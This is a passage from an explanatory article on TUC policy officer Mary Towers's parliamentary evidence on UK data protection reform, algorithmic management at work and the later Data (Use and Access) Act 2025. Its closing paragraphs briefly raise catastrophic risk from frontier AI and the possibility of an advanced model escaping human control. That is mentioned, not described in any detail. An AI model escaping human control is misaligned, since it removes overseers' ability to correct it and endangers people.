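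The Bill would have introduced a simpler assessment and removed the duty to seek people's views. Stephanie Peacock, a Labour MP, asked whether there were specific examples of unions using this consultation successfully. Towers praised Prospect's guidance and its training for reps, and mentioned similar work by other unions, but she did not describe a workplace where an assessment had changed an employer's plans. She also acknowledged that very few employers knew about the duty. The duty had probably achieved little so far, but reps can hold employers to it as long as it remains law.

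### Access requests

A subject access request is a person's legal request to see the personal data that an organisation holds about them. If a worker suspects that software has marked her down unfairly, a request may be her only way to find out what information the software used.

Employers could already refuse requests that were "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The Bill would have changed this to "vexatious or excessive", which Towers thought would give them very broad discretion. An employer might refuse just because the worker had asked several times before. Towers pointed out that workers can have good reasons to ask again, since one answer may show that they need to ask for something else. For example, a worker might learn from her first request that she has a productivity score, and need a second to see the data behind it.

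It is hard to tell how much more often employers would have refused. The law firm Clifford Chance suggested in *UK data reform resurrected* (2024) that the new wording may have been meant to bring the rules closer to freedom of information law, and noted that critics found the wording ambiguous.

There is better evidence that the requests themselves are useful. Alexandra Sinclair of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, testified straight after Towers and Pakes. She told the committee that drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had used access requests in litigation to find out how the companies had treated them unfairly. In its briefing, the TUC cited a "robo-firing" case in Amsterdam, in which drivers successfully relied on their rights to see their data and on the GDPR's rules about automated decisions.

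### Different pay for the same journey

Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, asked about apps that give more work to people who are always logged on. Towers replied that an algorithm might also pay people different rates for the same work. When Collins said he was asking about the amount of paid work people got, she agreed, but returned to rates, saying that two drivers may receive different pay for the same driving time because the algorithm predicts how long each group of drivers will hold out before taking a job.

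In an invented example of how that could work, the platform is willing to pay a driver up to £12 for a delivery. The platform infers from its data that one group of drivers usually accepts £8 straight away, while another tends to hold out for £10. The app offers £8 to a driver in the first group and £10 to a driver in the second. Both accept and do the same work, but the first driver earns £2 less, or £100 less over a week of 50 deliveries.

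This can be discriminatory even if the app has no data on anyone's sex or race. If more women than men have to finish in time to collect children from school, for instance, women might accept low offers more quickly, and the lower-paid group would then contain more women. Towers warned that an algorithm could replicate such existing inequalities. But if drivers accept quickly only because they are short of money, discrimination law may not help them, even if the result is unfair.

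The first driver would also struggle to discover the difference. An access request might show her what the app had offered her, but not what it had offered other drivers for the same journey. She would have to compare her data with theirs. Towers asked the committee for a right to data reciprocity, a TUC proposal that would make this comparison easier.

Her example shows how the problem could arise but not how common it is, because she did not name a platform that sets pay this way or cite a study of one. She did say that such issues spread well beyond the gig economy, into more traditional professions. Besides the TUC's red lines on transparency and discrimination, she proposed involving workers and unions at every stage, including when developers design the app. Pakes's evidence suggests this would be difficult. He told the committee that very few British companies develop their own AI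 and that most buy it on a global market. A union that can negotiate with the employer may therefore have no contact with the developer.

Mark Eastwood, a Conservative MP and a member of Prospect, asked how widespread surveillance technology was and how the Bill might affect its use. Towers repeated the TUC's 2021 finding that about 60 per cent of workers reported monitoring. She also cited research for the European Commission that found 20 per cent of people in Germany and 35 per cent in Spain were subject to algorithmic management. Pakes said around a third of Prospect members were digitally monitored or tracked. These figures measure different things, and neither witness estimated how the Bill would change them.

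### The minister's question about growth

Sir John Whittingdale, the minister for data, asked whether the witnesses accepted that the Bill would benefit their members overall by promoting growth and jobs, "if we get this right". Pakes replied that this last phrase was "doing a lot of heavy lifting", but he agreed with the aim. He quoted a saying from the Swedish union movement that workers should be scared of the old machines rather than the new ones.

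Towers asked in reply why respect for fundamental rights had to be in direct conflict with growth and innovation. She argued that a workplace where people are healthy and have dignity "can only be beneficial for productivity and growth".

This did not settle whether the Bill would be good for union members on balance. Towers also did not address the drawbacks of some protections. Impact assessments take staff time, and proper consultation may delay new software. Better working conditions might well make up for this, but Towers offered no evidence that they would. Pakes came closer to offering some when he told Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, that the UK's more productive competitors combine more automation with more worker participation. But those countries may be more productive for other reasons.

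### What happened to the Bill

The Bill fell when the prime minister called the 2024 general election, as Wilkins (2025) notes in *The Data (Use and Access) Bill is introduced*. That October the new Labour government introduced a replacement, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which left out the two changes that had most concerned Towers. It kept impact assessments in their existing form and dropped the word "vexatious".

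Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister responsible, told the House of Lords that the government had removed measures "watering down the accountability framework", according to Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024). This resembles the unions' argument but does not show that they persuaded the government. Clifford Chance thought ministers had dropped most of the abandoned proposals to protect the UK's "adequacy" status, the EU's recognition that British law protects data well enough for it to flow freely from Europe. The TUC had also raised the risk of losing this status.

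The replacement, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, became law on 19 June 2025, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Data Use and Access Bill receives Royal Assent*. It limits access requests differently, by entitling people only to what an organisation can find through a "reasonable and proportionate search", a rule that Parliament backdated to 1 January 2024. The law firm Kennedys explains in *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* that the regulator's guidance already took this approach, so the practical change may be small. Towers had worried about employers refusing to answer at all, whereas this rule concerns how hard they must look. But a worker who wants to know how a complicated system has used her data could still receive less than she hoped.

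Labour kept other parts of the old Bill. Towers had objected to a looser test for sending personal data abroad, because workers could lose track of what happened to their data. Labour's Bill requires protection in the other country to be "not materially lower" than in the UK, which may be less strict than the EU's requirement of essential equivalence.

The TUC had also opposed ending the general ban on significant decisions made entirely by software. Labour's Bill limited the ban to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health, and allowed other automated decisions if safeguards were in place. Baroness Jones argued that the old rules were so unclear that some organisations added a token human to get round them. Under the new rules, human involvement would count only if it was meaningful.

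### The January 2025 talk

On 21 January 2025 Towers spoke to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Modernising Employment, which was looking into digital hiring. Such groups are informal gatherings of MPs and peers with a shared interest. They are not committees of Parliament and cannot amend bills.

She concentrated on what workers had told the TUC. According to Recruiter's *More consultation needed with workers on introducing AI in workplace* (2025), they had said that AI-directed work was dehumanising, sometimes isolating and unsustainably intense, and that constant monitoring was stressful. She also warned that AI can reproduce bias in its training data ("garbage in, garbage out").

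Towers cited TUC polling in which about 70 per cent of workers thought employers should consult staff before introducing new technology. *Recruiter* reported the same figure for opposition to the use of AI in high-risk decisions, such as hiring and firing. The first figure fits the YouGov poll that the TUC published in April 2024, but in that poll 77 per cent opposed AI hiring decisions and 86 per cent opposed AI firing decisions. She may have been using another poll or rounding heavily.

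The undated slides for the APPG on Modernising Employment's *Artificial Intelligence in Work* appear to come from the same meeting. They list Keith Rosser, chair of the Better Hiring Institute, among the other speakers. He and Towers had both given evidence on the data Bill on the same afternoon in 2023. According to his slides, 70 per cent of recruiters think AI is improving their hiring decisions, and it saves them an average of 4.5 hours a week.

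Recruiters were judging their own decisions, and a rejected applicant might see them differently. Rosser's recommendations were still fairly close to the TUC's. He wanted humans involved in every hiring process and advised employers to audit their systems and publish an annual statement on how they use them.

### Interviews and conferences

Towers told the group that the TUC was "not anti-innovation" and wanted innovation to be fair. In 2021 she had similarly described the TUC to ITPro as "very pro-innovation but very anti-unfairness". She worried then that employers and technology companies would keep the benefits of AI for themselves.

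In July 2023 she told the BBC that AI was making "life changing" decisions about who gets a job and how and where people work (*AI: Workers need more protection, says TUC*). She compared Britain unfavourably with the EU, which was then passing its AI Act. McCulloch (2023) repeated her remarks for human resources readers in *Unions urge UK to better regulate AI*.

The BBC also interviewed Greg Jackson, chief executive of the energy supplier Octopus, who said AI was answering customers' emails and doing work that would otherwise need 250 more people. Customers gave the AI's emails a satisfaction rating of 80 to 85 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for those written by staff. This raises the question of job losses, which is separate from Towers's main subject, software that manages people. She mentioned job losses only briefly to MPs, citing a prediction by the head of IBM that AI and automation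 could within five years replace 30 per cent of roles that do not deal with customers.

She also spoke at OECD conferences on AI in 2022 and 2024, though the OECD's speaker pages do not record what she said. She chaired a panel on education, the performing arts and the public sector at the TUC's AI conference in April 2023, according to the programme from the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy.

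Pakes spoke there too. In Computer Weekly's *TUC says government is failing to protect workers from AI harms* (2023), he said that behind any AI that manages people "there is a boss", and that unions wanted to fix the relationship between the boss and the worker. He also complained that workers and unions were missing from the government's discussions of AI.

In January 2025, after Keir Starmer promised to "mainline" AI into Britain's veins, Towers appeared on the politics podcast The Bunker. Harrison interviewed her about how to make AI work for everyone, rather than only for large technology companies and employers that want to cut costs.

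### Frontier AI and present harms

Before the AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023, the Royal Academy of Engineering asked Towers about frontier AI, a loose term for the most advanced general-purpose models. She accepted that the risks of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking, were "worthy of consideration and attention", but she did not want governments to overlook immediate risks in favour of future ones. She said workers were already suffering from more intense work, poor health and discrimination, and that a lack of transparency made these harms hard to challenge.

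She thought frontier AI was relevant to work. In her view, generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, had made existing problems with privacy and inequality worse. She also feared that employers would use it to split jobs into small tasks for different people, making employment less secure. A staff translator's job, for example, could become a series of short checking tasks for freelancers.

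Towers hoped the summit would lead people to understand that a small group of politicians and technology executives could not solve these problems alone. She wanted unions to have a say, along with workers themselves, whom she called "the true experts on their roles".

People who prioritise the risks of advanced AI can reasonably reply that even a small chance of catastrophe could justify dealing with those risks first. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has warned that the risks could be profound without restraint. Introducing an interview with him in January 2026, the podcast The Rest Is Politics asked whether we should keep building AI if there were even a 1 per cent chance that it could destroy us. A tribunal can compensate someone for an unfair dismissal, and Parliament can correct a bad employment law, but nobody could put right a catastrophe on that scale.

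Towers could accept much of this, since she objected only to neglecting present harms. The disagreement is then mainly about how much governments can do at once. Rules for shortlisting software need different expertise from rules for frontier models, so a government could work on both, although one might take parliamentary time from the other. Her case for including workers is strongest on harms at work, because workers know how the software affects their jobs. That knowledge would help less in judging whether an advanced model could escape human control.
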